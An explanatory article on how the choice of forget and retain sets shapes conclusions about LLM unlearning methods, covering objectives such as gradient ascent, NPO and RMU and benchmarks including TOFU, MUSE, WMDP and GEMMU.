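# How the choice of forget and retain sets shapes conclusions about unlearning methods

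## Forget and retain sets and their place in an unlearning evaluation

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose particular data, facts or skills while keeping its other abilities, without retraining it from scratch. The idea grew out of privacy law. Since 2018, Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a qualified right to have companies erase their personal data, and many researchers think this right extends to models trained on those data. Lawyers still dispute this reading (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*). Taken literally, it would require a company to scrap a whole model because one person out of many thousands objected, and unlearning was meant to be a narrower remedy. Researchers have since applied unlearning to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind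 chatbots, and used it to target other material, such as copyrighted books and hazardous knowledge of biology or computer security.

Every attempt at unlearning needs two sets of examples, a forget set that defines what the model should lose and a retain set that defines what it should keep. Someone has to choose both before any method runs, and much of what researchers conclude about the method depends on that choice.

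### Retraining as the standard

Suppose a developer has trained a model on a dataset $D$ and now needs to remove the influence of a part of it, $D_f$. The cleanest remedy is to discard the model and train a new one on the remainder, $D_r = D \setminus D_f$, because data that a model never saw cannot have influenced its parameters. Researchers call this the gold standard, and an unlearned model should ideally match the model it produces, the retrained reference. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), defines this match strictly. Because training involves chance, exact unlearning requires the unlearned and the retrained parameters to follow the same probability distribution. This is a much stronger condition than agreement on a finite list of prompts.

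Retraining takes a lot of computation because it starts over from scratch, and thousands of people may each file a request. A developer could batch the requests, but Bogen and colleagues note that this could still mean many runs. An older shortcut called SISA splits the data into shards, trains a separate sub-model on each, and retrains only the sub-model whose shard held the unwanted record. It saved a lot of computation on image classification and tabular data. But the developer must plan for it before training and store much more, and Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, judge it rarely practical for modern language models. Outside researchers often cannot retrain at all because they do not have the training data.

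So most work on LLMs uses an approximation, adjusting the finished model with a short extra run of training. If researchers added the knowledge themselves through a brief fine-tuning run, they can produce an approximate reference with little compute by repeating that run without the forget data, then compare the unlearned model against it. Several popular benchmarks work this way.

### The objective and five methods

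Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write the usual problem as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y\mid x;\theta)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is a response. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model unlearns the forget data, the retain loss $\ell_r$ falls as the model predicts the retain data better, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the retain loss. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to $y$ after the prompt $x$. The methods differ mostly in the forget loss.

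Gradient ascent (GA) uses only the forget set. It reverses ordinary training by raising the model's loss on the forget data, which means $\ell_f = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ with $\lambda = 0$. Because $\ell_f$ has no lower bound, the optimiser can keep lowering it long after the model can no longer produce the answer. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the model's general ability quickly dropped to zero, while its forgetting score improved briefly and then fell too. The model then produced gibberish. They called this failure catastrophic collapse.

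Gradient difference (GradDiff) uses the same forget loss and adds the retain term. Each update raises the loss on forget examples and lowers it on retain examples.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget data as answers that a user disliked. Its forget loss is

$$\ell_f = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

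where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a setting. This loss cannot fall below zero. In effect NPO is GA with a brake: the push on each example fades as its probability drops below the starting value, and the method turns back into GA as $\beta$ approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues proved that the drift towards collapse is exponentially slower than under GA. In practice researchers usually add a retain term.

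SimNPO, from Fan and colleagues, drops the comparison with the starting model and normalizes by response length instead, replacing the ratio in the formula with $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta/|y|}$. They argued that NPO gives too much weight to examples the model had barely learned and too little to those it had learned well.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced another method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which works on activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers. At a chosen layer, RMU steers the activations for forget data towards a fixed random vector and keeps those for retain data close to their original values.

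Except in plain GA, then, the retain data affect the update itself as well as its score. Xu and colleagues observe that RMU protects the benign activations it samples, so its protection extends only as far as the retain data. They also cite a test of NPO in which raising the weight of the retain loss at first improved both forgetting and general ability, but raising it further made forgetting worse. Retention and forgetting therefore do not always compete, and the balance between them matters as well as the choice of loss.

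### Four roles under two names

The formula contains $D_f$ and $D_r$ once each, but an evaluation needs each of them twice, once to update the model and once to score the update. Papers tend to use the same two names for both purposes, so $D_f$ can mean the forget training data or the forget test questions, and $D_r$ can mean the retain training data or the retain test questions.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 question-answer pairs for each. One of them is a novelist named Carmen Montenegro. One pair asks what genre she mainly writes in, and the answer is historical fiction. The experimenters first fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs so that it learns these facts.

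Suppose an unlearning request names Montenegro. If the question and answer about Montenegro's genre are used as forget training data, they go into the forget loss, and the method makes that answer, in that wording, less likely. If the question is used as a forget test, the evaluator pairs it with a reworded correct answer ("primary literary genre is Historical Fiction") and some false ones, such as romance, and compares their probabilities. A stricter evaluator might ask for a list of historical novelists and check whether Montenegro appears.

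If the request had named a different author, the same question-answer pair would have been in the retain set. If the pair were used for training, it would enter the retain loss, and the update would keep the answer likely. If it were used for testing, answering "historical fiction" would count in the model's favour.

Even when a benchmark supplies a single retain set, the pairs used in the unlearning update can differ from the pairs the method is supposed to preserve. When the task is to forget 5% of the authors in TOFU, the forget set has 200 pairs and the retain set has 3,800. To keep computation in proportion to the forget set, Maini and colleagues draw one random retain pair for every forget pair. Five passes make at most 1,000 draws, so the update never uses most of the retain set. A researcher with a larger compute budget who used all 3,800 pairs would also report results on "the same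 retain set", even though the update had used quite different data.

The opposite fault is to use the same examples for both the unlearning update and the test. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, reviewed eight earlier benchmarks for models that handle images as well as text. Five tested forgetting and retention on the same examples used for the update, and the other three separated training from testing only in part. In a representative run, accuracy on forget items was lower for the training examples than for held-out ones, and accuracy on retain items was higher, so testing on the training examples made the method look better on both measures. The gap was much wider for concepts presented as pictures than as text. Photographs of Tokyo Tower can vary in angle, background and style, and a model may lose the ones it trained on while still recognising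 the tower. How separate the training and test examples need to be depends on the purpose of the unlearning. Chew and colleagues grant that testing on the training example may be good enough when the target is an exact string, such as a password.

### Three goals that call for different sets

People use the one word for at least three aims, and papers do not always state which they have in mind.

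One goal of unlearning is to remove the influence of particular records, as in a GDPR request. The forget set is those records, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. Success means matching a model retrained without the records, which may still answer some questions about them correctly. Fan and colleagues report a case where a model trained on certain books scored 58.32 on questions about them, and a model retrained without the books still scored 28.90, presumably through guesswork and inference from other text. SimNPO lowered the score to 0.00, which overshoots the retrained model's score, although a table with a downward arrow at the head of the column, meaning lower is better, makes it look like a perfect result.

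Another aim is to remove knowledge of a subject. No list of records defines a subject such as "Spiderman", an example from Bogen and colleagues. Deleting only the copyrighted images would leave pictures of children in Halloween costumes, while also deleting comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would remove far too much. Retraining gives little guidance, because somebody must still decide which documents to leave out. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, explain that the forget test questions therefore have to cover many phrasings of a few facts, whereas the retain test questions have to represent every fact outside the target, a huge set that nobody has written down. In their view, the retain set defines the effective forget set, because the choice of what to keep determines where the subject's boundary lies.

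The remaining aim is to suppress an output, which is judged only by the model's behaviour. The forget test should use prompts that might elicit the output, including adversarial ones, and the retain test should include harmless requests that resemble them. The retrained reference is almost useless here, because a model that never saw a certain phone number can still produce it after learning how phone numbers look. Conversely, a filter that blocks Spiderman has to be able to recognise him. A filter that searches for the forgotten authors' names and returns a stock refusal when it finds one scores almost perfectly on TOFU but removes nothing from the model.

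A result for one aim therefore carries over poorly to the others, because the method with the best refusals may not have deleted anything and even a perfectly retrained model may leak information. Maini and colleagues note that real requests pose two problems, first finding the forget data and then unlearning them. TOFU addresses only the second, since it supplies the data. They add that finding an exact retain set is just as hard.

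### The benchmarks most papers use

Five benchmarks come up repeatedly. TOFU, just described, uses invented authors. MUSE (Shi et al., 2024) uses news articles and copyrighted books, and tests for verbatim recall, knowledge of the contents, and signs that the text was in the training data. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) uses expert-written multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Who's Harry Potter (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) targets everything a model knows about the novels and measures it with 300 questions. RWKU (Real World Knowledge Unlearning) targets knowledge about 200 real celebrities.

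*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared software library for unlearning tests, makes the same distinction between them. TOFU and MUSE target specific training examples, which experimenters first add to the model by fine-tuning. WMDP, RWKU and Who's Harry Potter target a broader concept in an off-the-shelf model.

Sorting three of them by role shows how little the phrase "forget set" has in common from one to the next.

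| | TOFU | WMDP | RWKU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget training data | Question-answer pairs on 2, 10 or 20 invented authors | Research papers and documents from the hazardous fields | None supplied; text that the target model writes about the person |
| Forget test questions | The same questions, with reworded and false answers | Multiple-choice questions | Questions and adversarial probes about the person |
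| Retain training data | Pairs on the other invented authors | General text, commonly WikiText | None supplied |
| Retain test questions | The same pairs, plus real authors and world facts | MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | Neighbouring facts and general ability tests |

The WMDP column follows common practice, which *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still used in November 2026. The RWKU arrangement has no corpus to forget, so it prompts the model for what it knows. *Confess What You Know* (2026) observes that unlearning methods nonetheless tend to assume that the forget set covers the whole target.

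This format was already dominant in 2024. In *Position*, a critique of unlearning benchmarks, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 72 papers from that year in a public reading list and found that 82% evaluated with a forget set and a retain set. Five benchmarks accounted for almost half of the papers, and TOFU and WMDP alone for 31%. They list the five as TOFU, WMDP, Who's Harry Potter, a test of verbatim data extraction and a safety dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF, though their descriptions of the benchmarks cover RWKU instead of PKU-SafeRLHF. Papers that used the five drew over 80% of the citations in the sample. These proportions are rough, because a reading list reflects the tastes of whoever keeps it.

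By 2026 researchers had more options. Xu and colleagues, who cover work up to late August of that year, list fifteen benchmarks and ways of building forget sets. One includes documents that deliberately share content between the forget and retain sets, and another separates knowledge from original training and knowledge from fine-tuning. They still call building benchmarks a bottleneck, and want each suite to check that the model knew the target before unlearning.

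### What a score belongs to

The forgetting score a paper reports for an unlearning method is specific to the model, forget set and retain set used. Changing any of these can change the score, sometimes enough to reverse a ranking of methods.

Fan and colleagues ran GradDiff and NPO on two benchmarks. On TOFU, with 5% of the authors in the forget set, they measured forgetting with a p-value, where a high value means that a statistical test cannot distinguish the unlearned model from the retrained reference. NPO reached 0.79 and GradDiff about 0.000000004, with nearly equal general ability. On the news articles in MUSE, the retrained reference scored 33.32 on questions about the forgotten articles. GradDiff scored 31.29, close to that target, while NPO scored 56.93, nearer the untouched model's 62.93. NPO kept more of the retained knowledge (37.58 against 28.21, down from 54.31 before unlearning),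 so GradDiff was not simply the better method there. But on forgetting scores alone, NPO wins on TOFU and GradDiff wins on MUSE. The texts, the metric and the exact version of the model all differed between the benchmarks, so the comparison cannot show that the forget set alone caused the reversal.

The same researchers also ran a more controlled comparison within TOFU, splitting the forget data by answer length. NPO's p-value was 0.58 on the shorter half and 0.81 on the longer half. Both are well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so NPO passes on each half and the difference is only weak evidence. It fits their account of how NPO distributes unlearning across the forget data, and it suggests that choosing mostly short answers for the forget set would make NPO look somewhat worse.

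The model matters too. Chew and colleagues tested KL minimisation, a relative of GradDiff that ties the model's predictions on retain data to those it made before unlearning. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it cut accuracy on held-out image questions about the forget concepts from 74.86% to 47.26%. On Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on the same questions barely changed, from 88.82% to 88.81%. Training settings can matter as much. On LLaVA, RMU clearly outperformed KL minimisation at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ but did much worse than it at $5\times10^{-5}$.

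None of this would do much harm if papers limited their claims to the combination they tested, but Thaker and colleagues found that they mostly do not. Most of the papers the team reviewed cited benchmark results as measures of success without qualification. The WMDP paper had warned that testing on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety, but several later papers still used no other benchmark.

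More recent work gives the data more weight. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026), on making coding models forget outdated programming interfaces, argues that the way forget data are constructed determines what a method must remove and whether anyone can meaningfully evaluate it. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) traces unreliable verdicts to forget sets that do not match what the model actually knows, which can raise or lower a score. Peleg and colleagues found that methods improved substantially when trained on a corpus that distinguished more finely between facts to forget and facts to retain. They concluded that training data matter as much as algorithm design. If so, some of the progress credited to new methods may be due to better training data.

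## Invented people and facts as the forget set

The most commonly used forget set, TOFU, describes invented authors, so researchers know exactly where a model could have learned the facts about them. But such facts seem easier to remove than those a model learns in its original training, and by late 2026 several teams had tried to measure the difference.

### TOFU's construction

Maini and colleagues wanted to simulate a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and asks a company to forget them. It is hard to know how often a real person appears in a web-trained model's data, so they had GPT-4 invent authors. Their first attempt, a plain prompt for 50 authors, produced mostly authors born between 1970 and 1980, with book titles that often repeated words like "tides", "shadows" and "whispers". The researchers worried that these patterns, carried over from pre-training, would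 give a model a second source of knowledge about the authors. For the final version, they fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, gender, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and seeded the book titles with words from real ones. They also told GPT-4 to put the author's full name in every question.

The model is then fine-tuned for five passes over the 4,000 question-answer pairs about the invented authors. This raises Llama-2-7B's score on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, from 0.36 to 0.98. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data), and the retrained reference model is fine-tuned only on the rest.

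TOFU measures utility on the retained fictional authors, on real authors and on general facts about the world, which are progressively further from the forget set. Each of these gets three scores, and "model utility" is the harmonic mean of all nine, so one score near zero makes model utility low.

Forgetting has its own test. For each forget question $q$, the evaluator takes a reworded correct answer $\tilde a$ and five false answers $\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_5$ and computes the truth ratio

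$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}P(\hat a_i\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

where the exponents correct for the length of the answers. A low ratio means that the model still prefers the truth. The evaluator computes the ratios for the unlearned model and for the retrained reference, and compares the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. "Forget quality" is the p-value of this test.

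A p-value depends on the number of questions as well as on what the model has learned. Maini and colleagues tested the model fine-tuned on all the invented authors, before any unlearning, and got about $10^{-19}$ on the 10% split (400 questions), $5\times10^{-15}$ on the 5% split (200 questions) and $5\times10^{-4}$ on the 1% split (40 questions). The p-value probably rises because a test with fewer questions detects less. A pass on the 1% split is therefore weaker evidence of unlearning than a pass on the 10% split.

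None of the four baseline methods in the original paper passed on the 1% split. Some reached high p-values on larger forget sets, but by then the models were useless. When asked about an author's future plans, one model produced a phrase ending in "running running running". Methods then improved quickly, and by June 2024 *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) had reported a forget quality of 0.99 out of 1 on the 1% split. The 10% split is still used, for example in *Unlearning What Matters* (2026).

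### Why invented facts may be easy to remove

The model learns TOFU's facts last, in a short fine-tuning run, and learns nothing afterwards that builds on them. The facts are also isolated, since no other document mentions TOFU's invented authors. The original model lacks the facts, and its weights are close to those of the fine-tuned model. Raising the loss on the forget pairs roughly reverses the fine-tuning.

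In an appendix to the TOFU paper, Maini and colleagues compared the original Llama-2-7B, which was not trained on any of the invented authors, with the retrained reference on the forget questions. The p-value was 0.17 on the 1% split, 0.03 on the 5% split and 0.003 on the 10% split. On the smallest split, therefore, discarding the whole fine-tuning run passes a test that all four baselines failed. It fails on the larger splits, presumably because the reference has learned from the other authors how TOFU answers are usually worded. It also doesn't solve the task, because the original model cannot answer questions about the authors it is supposed to retain.

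Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured how strongly the loss on a text responds to each of the model's weights, and how far unlearning shifts this pattern. On WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark, nine of twelve methods shifted the pattern for the forget text by between 2.8% and 14.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. On TOFU, most runs produced almost no shift. Ataee and Triantafillou think this is to be expected when a method only has to remove the traces of a fine-tuning run. They add that a method that failed would also produce almost no shift, so interpreting the result requires a behavioural test as well. Fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because experimenters also fine-tuned the model on the books in MUSE, and the shifts there were clear.

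Whether facts are isolated from each other probably matters separately from how recently the model learned them. *Behemoth* (2026) cites an experiment in which Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on facts with deep relationships between them. These facts were as recent as TOFU's, but unlearning methods either failed to remove the facts that followed from the forgotten ones or destroyed unrelated information.

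Unlearning some of TOFU's invented authors can also damage what the model knows about the others, though. When Maini and colleagues used GradDiff to remove 5% of the invented authors, scores fell steeply on the retained ones, which the model had learned in the same training run. Scores fell less on real authors and hardly changed on world facts.

### Real and invented faces and landmarks

The most direct comparison of fine-tuned and pre-trained knowledge comes from GEMMU, a benchmark that Chew and colleagues published in October 2026. Six of the eight earlier image-and-text benchmarks they reviewed relied on fine-tuned knowledge, meaning facts that a short training run put into the model just before unlearning. GEMMU's main part uses pre-trained knowledge, which the model acquired in its original training, and covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits.

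Chew and colleagues added 40 invented people and 40 invented landmarks, such as the Scarlet Whispers Abbey, and fine-tuned the models on them. This let them compare real faces with invented ones and real landmarks with invented ones under the same unlearning settings. In both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, NPO sharply reduced accuracy on the invented items within the first pass over the data, while accuracy on the real ones fell much more slowly. Averaged over eight methods, the gap was in the same direction but smaller, partly because some methods caused almost no forgetting and others severely damaged the model.

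I would not read the gap as purely an effect of when the model learned something.

The pairs match in category but differ in amount of exposure as well as timing. A famous face has appeared many times and in many contexts in a model's original training, while an invented face appeared only in one short run. Both the fine-tuning and the unlearning also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Knowledge confined to those added weights could be unusually easy to cancel, and Chew and colleagues accept that full fine-tuning might behave differently.

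They then ran nine methods on the real concepts, using five training images and ten test images per concept and rewording the questions for the test. Of the four methods not yet described, SCRUB pushes the model's answers on forget data away from those of a frozen copy, IDK trains the model to say it does not know, LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on unrelated answers, and MANU removes neurons. The table gives accuracy (%) on held-out multiple-choice questions, with the concept shown in a picture or named in text. The rank also counts fill-in-the-blank and free-answer questions.

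| Method | LLaVA forget, picture | LLaVA forget, text | LLaVA retain, picture | LLaVA rank | Qwen forget, picture | Qwen forget, text | Qwen retain, picture | Qwen rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 74.86 | 79.89 | 72.29 | – | 88.82 | 86.32 | 86.69 | – |
| GA | 64.76 | 65.87 | 60.97 | 8 | 67.76 | 65.97 | 64.83 | 8 |
| GradDiff | 4.33 | 0.00 | 48.49 | 1 | 13.91 | 31.10 | 56.70 | 2 |
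| SCRUB | 19.17 | 75.19 | 69.50 | 4 | 3.07 | 41.22 | 84.11 | 1 |
| KL minimisation | 47.26 | 30.81 | 68.87 | 3 | 88.81 | 86.10 | 86.76 | 7 |
| NPO | 72.08 | 79.34 | 69.18 | 9 | 68.63 | 66.17 | 65.44 | 9 |
| IDK | 60.81 | 71.82 | 69.69 | 2 | 65.17 | 86.38 | 53.84 | 3 |
| LLMU | 66.84 | 73.50 | 65.06 | 7 | 86.17 | 83.76 | 84.78 | 6 |
| RMU | 4.54 | 74.11 | 65.74 | 5 | 2.48 | 83.91 | 84.34 | 4 |
| MANU | 60.14 | 70.35 | 63.78 | 6 | 49.65 | 35.62 | 76.31 | 5 |

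No method removes the targeted knowledge while preserving the rest. GradDiff forgets the most on LLaVA but cuts accuracy on the retain set by a third. RMU breaks the link between the picture and the knowledge. On Qwen, the model can no longer answer questions about a landmark from its photograph, but it answers them almost as well as before when given the name. NPO, which did well on TOFU, comes last on both models. MANU beat GradDiff on an earlier benchmark of invented people, but GradDiff beats MANU here.

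The ranking uses the average retain score minus the average forget score, so a method can rise by teaching the model the retain concepts better than it knew them before. IDK ranks second on LLaVA even though the model still gets 60.81% of the forget pictures right. Its rank is largely due to the retain set, where accuracy on fill-in-the-blank picture questions rose from 40.38% to 87.80%.

KL minimisation and RMU swap ranks on LLaVA when the learning rate changes, so a benchmark that gives every method the same settings could have ranked either one first, and five of the eight earlier benchmarks did use the same settings for every method.

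Chew and colleagues therefore tried four learning rates for each method that has one, and chose between them using only the training examples. This is fairer, but the search may have been too narrow. On Qwen, six of the eight methods did best at the highest rate in their range, so a wider search could have changed the ranking. The clearest example is KL minimisation, which had no effect and came seventh on Qwen, where its range stopped at $2\times10^{-5}$, but came third on LLaVA, where its range went up to $5\times10^{-5}$.

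### A proof that pre-trained knowledge costs more to remove

Chew and colleagues also give a theoretical argument in Proposition 1. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights after the original training and $\theta_u$ the weights after unlearning. The score $s_{\text{target}}$ measures knowledge of the target, and $s_{\text{heldout}}$ measures knowledge of other concepts. Forgetting succeeds when $s_{\text{target}}$ falls to a threshold $\tau$ or below, and the retention cost is $C=s_{\text{heldout}}(\theta_0)-s_{\text{heldout}}(\theta_u)$.

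Fine-tuning a model on the target knowledge moves its weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_0+\Delta$. Subtracting $\Delta$ restores the original model, which never knew the target, so this removes the target without any loss of retained knowledge.

For pre-trained knowledge there is no such earlier state, because $\theta_0$ itself knows the target. Its score has to fall by at least $\gamma=s_{\text{target}}(\theta_0)-\tau$, and the proposition says that the cost of any successful unlearning near $\theta_0$ then satisfies

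$$C\;\ge\;\frac{\gamma}{K}\Big(\frac{\mu}{2}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{K}-\varepsilon_0\Big)\;>\;0.$$

The constants come from three assumptions:

- The target score changes by at most $K$ per unit of movement in the weights. To lose $\gamma$, the weights must therefore move a distance $d$ of at least $\gamma/K$.
- The model is already close to its best on the other concepts, so a small movement can improve them at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_0$.
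- Any movement of length $d$ also carries a penalty on the other concepts of at least $\mu d^2/2$.

The possible gain is then at most $\varepsilon_0 d$ and the penalty at least $\mu d^2/2$, so the penalty exceeds the gain once $d$ is greater than $2\varepsilon_0/\mu$. A further condition, $\varepsilon_0<\mu\gamma/2K$, guarantees that forgetting requires moving at least that far.

The result depends mostly on the third assumption. Because it applies to movement in every direction, it rules out any direction that changes the target and little else, which is what an unlearning method is meant to find. A model with billions of weights may well have such directions. Chew and colleagues call the assumption strong and the result conditional. In effect, they assume that pre-trained knowledge is entangled with everything else and work out what follows, so the proof is not evidence that it is entangled.

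The half about fine-tuned knowledge also has a gap, because its measure of damage covers only concepts that the original model already knew. On TOFU, going back to $\theta_0$ would delete the facts about all 200 authors, including the 180 or more that the model should keep. Going back therefore does damage whenever the retain set contains facts from the same fine-tuning run. It also requires a copy of $\theta_0$ or $\Delta$, which most unlearning methods have to work without.

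### The cost to general ability

Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) had earlier reported a far larger difference in *PULSE*. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on 100 invented people and made it forget 50 of them. For pre-trained knowledge, they picked 45 celebrities the model could already answer questions about well, and made it forget 20. They used GA, GA with a KL penalty, and NPO. Accuracy on the people to be forgotten fell in both cases. But on MMBench, a general test of skills such as recognising objects and reading charts, forgetting the invented people lowered the score by at most about 10% of its original value, while forgetting the celebrities lowered it by more than 90%.

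A model that loses 90% of its general ability is broken, and more careful settings might have avoided that. Besides the source of the knowledge, the runs on invented people and the runs on celebrities also differed in the number of people to forget, and the paper mentions LoRA for the former but not the latter. If the celebrity runs updated every weight, that could explain part of the gap. PULSE agrees with GEMMU on the direction of the gap, but its 10% and 90% are poor estimates of the size.

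Unlearning invented people also damaged what the model was meant to keep. In one GA run that Kawakami and colleagues report, apparently from this setting, the MMBench score fell only from 75.1 to 71.1, but accuracy on picture questions about the people to be kept fell from 70.0% to 14.8%. As with TOFU's invented authors, the harm fell mostly on facts from the same fine-tuning run, which a general benchmark does not test. When the researchers split the 50 invented people into five requests of ten, the model had lost almost all of its general ability after the fifth. Fine-tuned facts are easy to remove in a single batch, which is how TOFU tests them, but real deletion requests would arrive over time.

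### A filter that passes TOFU

The instruction to put the author's name in every question made TOFU vulnerable to a simple name filter. Thaker and colleagues ran the filter described in the previous section, which searches both the question and the model's answer for any forget author's full name. It refused 100% of forget questions on the 1% and 5% splits and 99.7% on the 10% split, and it refused no retain questions. The only miss was a question-answer pair that contained just the author's surname. The filter also catches questions that omit the name, such as one asking who was born in Astana on a certain day in 1952, because the name appears in the answer.

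These figures count refusals and do not measure forget quality, TOFU's main statistic, which the filter does not defeat. Forget quality cannot be computed for the filter, because the filter gives every answer containing the name a probability of zero, which leaves the truth ratio undefined. The filter would not match the retrained reference anyway, since a model never trained on an author would usually make up an answer. The refusals do show that a list of at most twenty names is enough to tell the forget questions from the retain questions. A method that trains the weights could exploit the same cue by teaching the model to behave differently when one of those names appears, and many of TOFU's questions would not reveal this. Questions that name a forget author and a retain author together are harder for such methods. Names are a less reliable cue for real people, who share names, go by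 nicknames and appear in text that never names them.

### What the retrained reference makes possible

Despite this experiment, Thaker and colleagues recommend that researchers focus on removing fine-tuning data, as in TOFU, because retraining is possible there and gives an accurate baseline. GEMMU has no retrained model for comparison, and its results show why one matters. Its sample multiple-choice questions have four options, so a model that knew nothing about a landmark should be right about a quarter of the time. GradDiff scored 4.33% on pictures and 0.00% on text, so the model was either avoiding the correct answer or no longer giving usable answers. GEMMU's ranking counts these scores as excellent forgetting.

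Dorna and colleagues ranked eight methods on TOFU, where they did have a reference. SimNPO came first, RMU second and GradDiff last. GradDiff had the highest forgetting score, 0.97 out of 1, but a privacy score of only 0.003, because the model no longer behaved like one that had never seen the data. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, and Dorna and colleagues found that combining the scores differently produced very different rankings. Still, an evaluator without a reference could not have noticed that GradDiff had gone too far.

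Invented facts also let researchers check how well unlearning metrics work. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on data that included the invented authors in the forget set and 30 on data that did not, then measured how well each metric separated the two groups. The truth ratio did best, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. It did much worse when they retrained unlearned models on the forget data. Many relearned the facts faster than a model never trained on them, even though their truth ratios had indicated that the facts were gone. With real celebrities, researchers could get 30 models that had not seen the facts only by training them from scratch.

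*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses "untraining" and "unlearning" for roughly the two aims described earlier, removing particular records and removing knowledge of a subject. It adds that unlearning may have to work from only some examples of the concept. The two coincide when the forget set contains every example, as in TOFU, where the 20 pairs about an author are all the model has seen of that author. This is almost never true for a real person or a hazardous subject. TOFU can therefore show whether a method undoes a known and complete set of recent examples, and how much it damages their neighbours, but not whether the method can remove a concept when given only some examples of it.

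TOFU's results should apply best to a company that fine-tunes a model on customer records and must later delete one customer. But if the fine-tuning was short, the company could repeat it without that customer's records, which is how TOFU produces its reference model. Easy retraining makes the benchmark trustworthy, but it also removes much of the need for unlearning. For knowledge from the original training, where unlearning is needed, a good TOFU score is mainly a reason to test the method further.

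Researchers can also keep the reference without relying on fine-tuning. *Behemoth* trains models entirely on synthetic data. *Hubble* (2025) inserts test material into ordinary pre-training text and provides matching models trained without that material. Few groups could afford to train such pairs, since the largest used 500 billion tokens (word fragments) of text, but others can use *Hubble*'s models as a benchmark. *Hubble* tested RMU and two other methods on copyright and privacy material, using its largest model, which has 8 billion parameters. The goal was to match the model trained without the material on the forget set and the original model everywhere else, and none of the three methods achieved this.

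## Stand-ins for hazardous knowledge as the forget set

Researchers who want a model to lose dangerous knowledge cannot invent the forget set, because the model must already know the material. They also cannot safely publish the real material, so they must use a proxy. In WMDP, the most common one, multiple-choice questions stand in for the knowledge an attacker would need, and a corpus of research papers and code stands in for the data from which the model learned the answers. Researchers apply the unlearning method to the corpus and score the model on the questions, but they want to know how much the model could still help an attacker.

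### How WMDP stands in for the hazard

Li and colleagues began with threat models of the stages an attacker would go through in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants then wrote 3,668 four-option questions about knowledge that would help an attacker through those stages: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the set cost over $200,000 to develop.

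The WMDP questions deliberately leave out the most dangerous facts. Li and colleagues divide knowledge into three kinds: general science, which a model should keep; hazardous knowledge, which they would not publish; and, in between, the precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge. WMDP tests the kind in between, on the theory that a model without it could not reach the hazardous knowledge. The team removed any question that an expert flagged as sensitive and had the rest assessed against US export controls. They also favoured offensive knowledge over defensive, since a model that forgets biosafety procedures is less useful to the people who need them.

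Li and colleagues assume that an unlearning method sees only separate forget training data and never the questions, because they want it to generalise from limited samples to a whole field. The biology forget corpus consists of papers the question writers had used, taken from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for terms connected with attack techniques. A language model then rated each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive cybersecurity content, and they kept those that scored 9 or above. They did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

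Each of the two fields also has its own retain corpus, one of general biology papers that avoid the forget topics and one of GitHub text on subjects such as databases and operating systems. Li and colleagues released these corpora for others to try, but trained on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead. Their method, RMU, worked better when the retain data had little in common with the forget data, since training on similar text could restore the knowledge being removed. They tested retention with MMLU, focusing on college biology, virology, college computer science and computer security, and with MT-Bench, which rates conversation.

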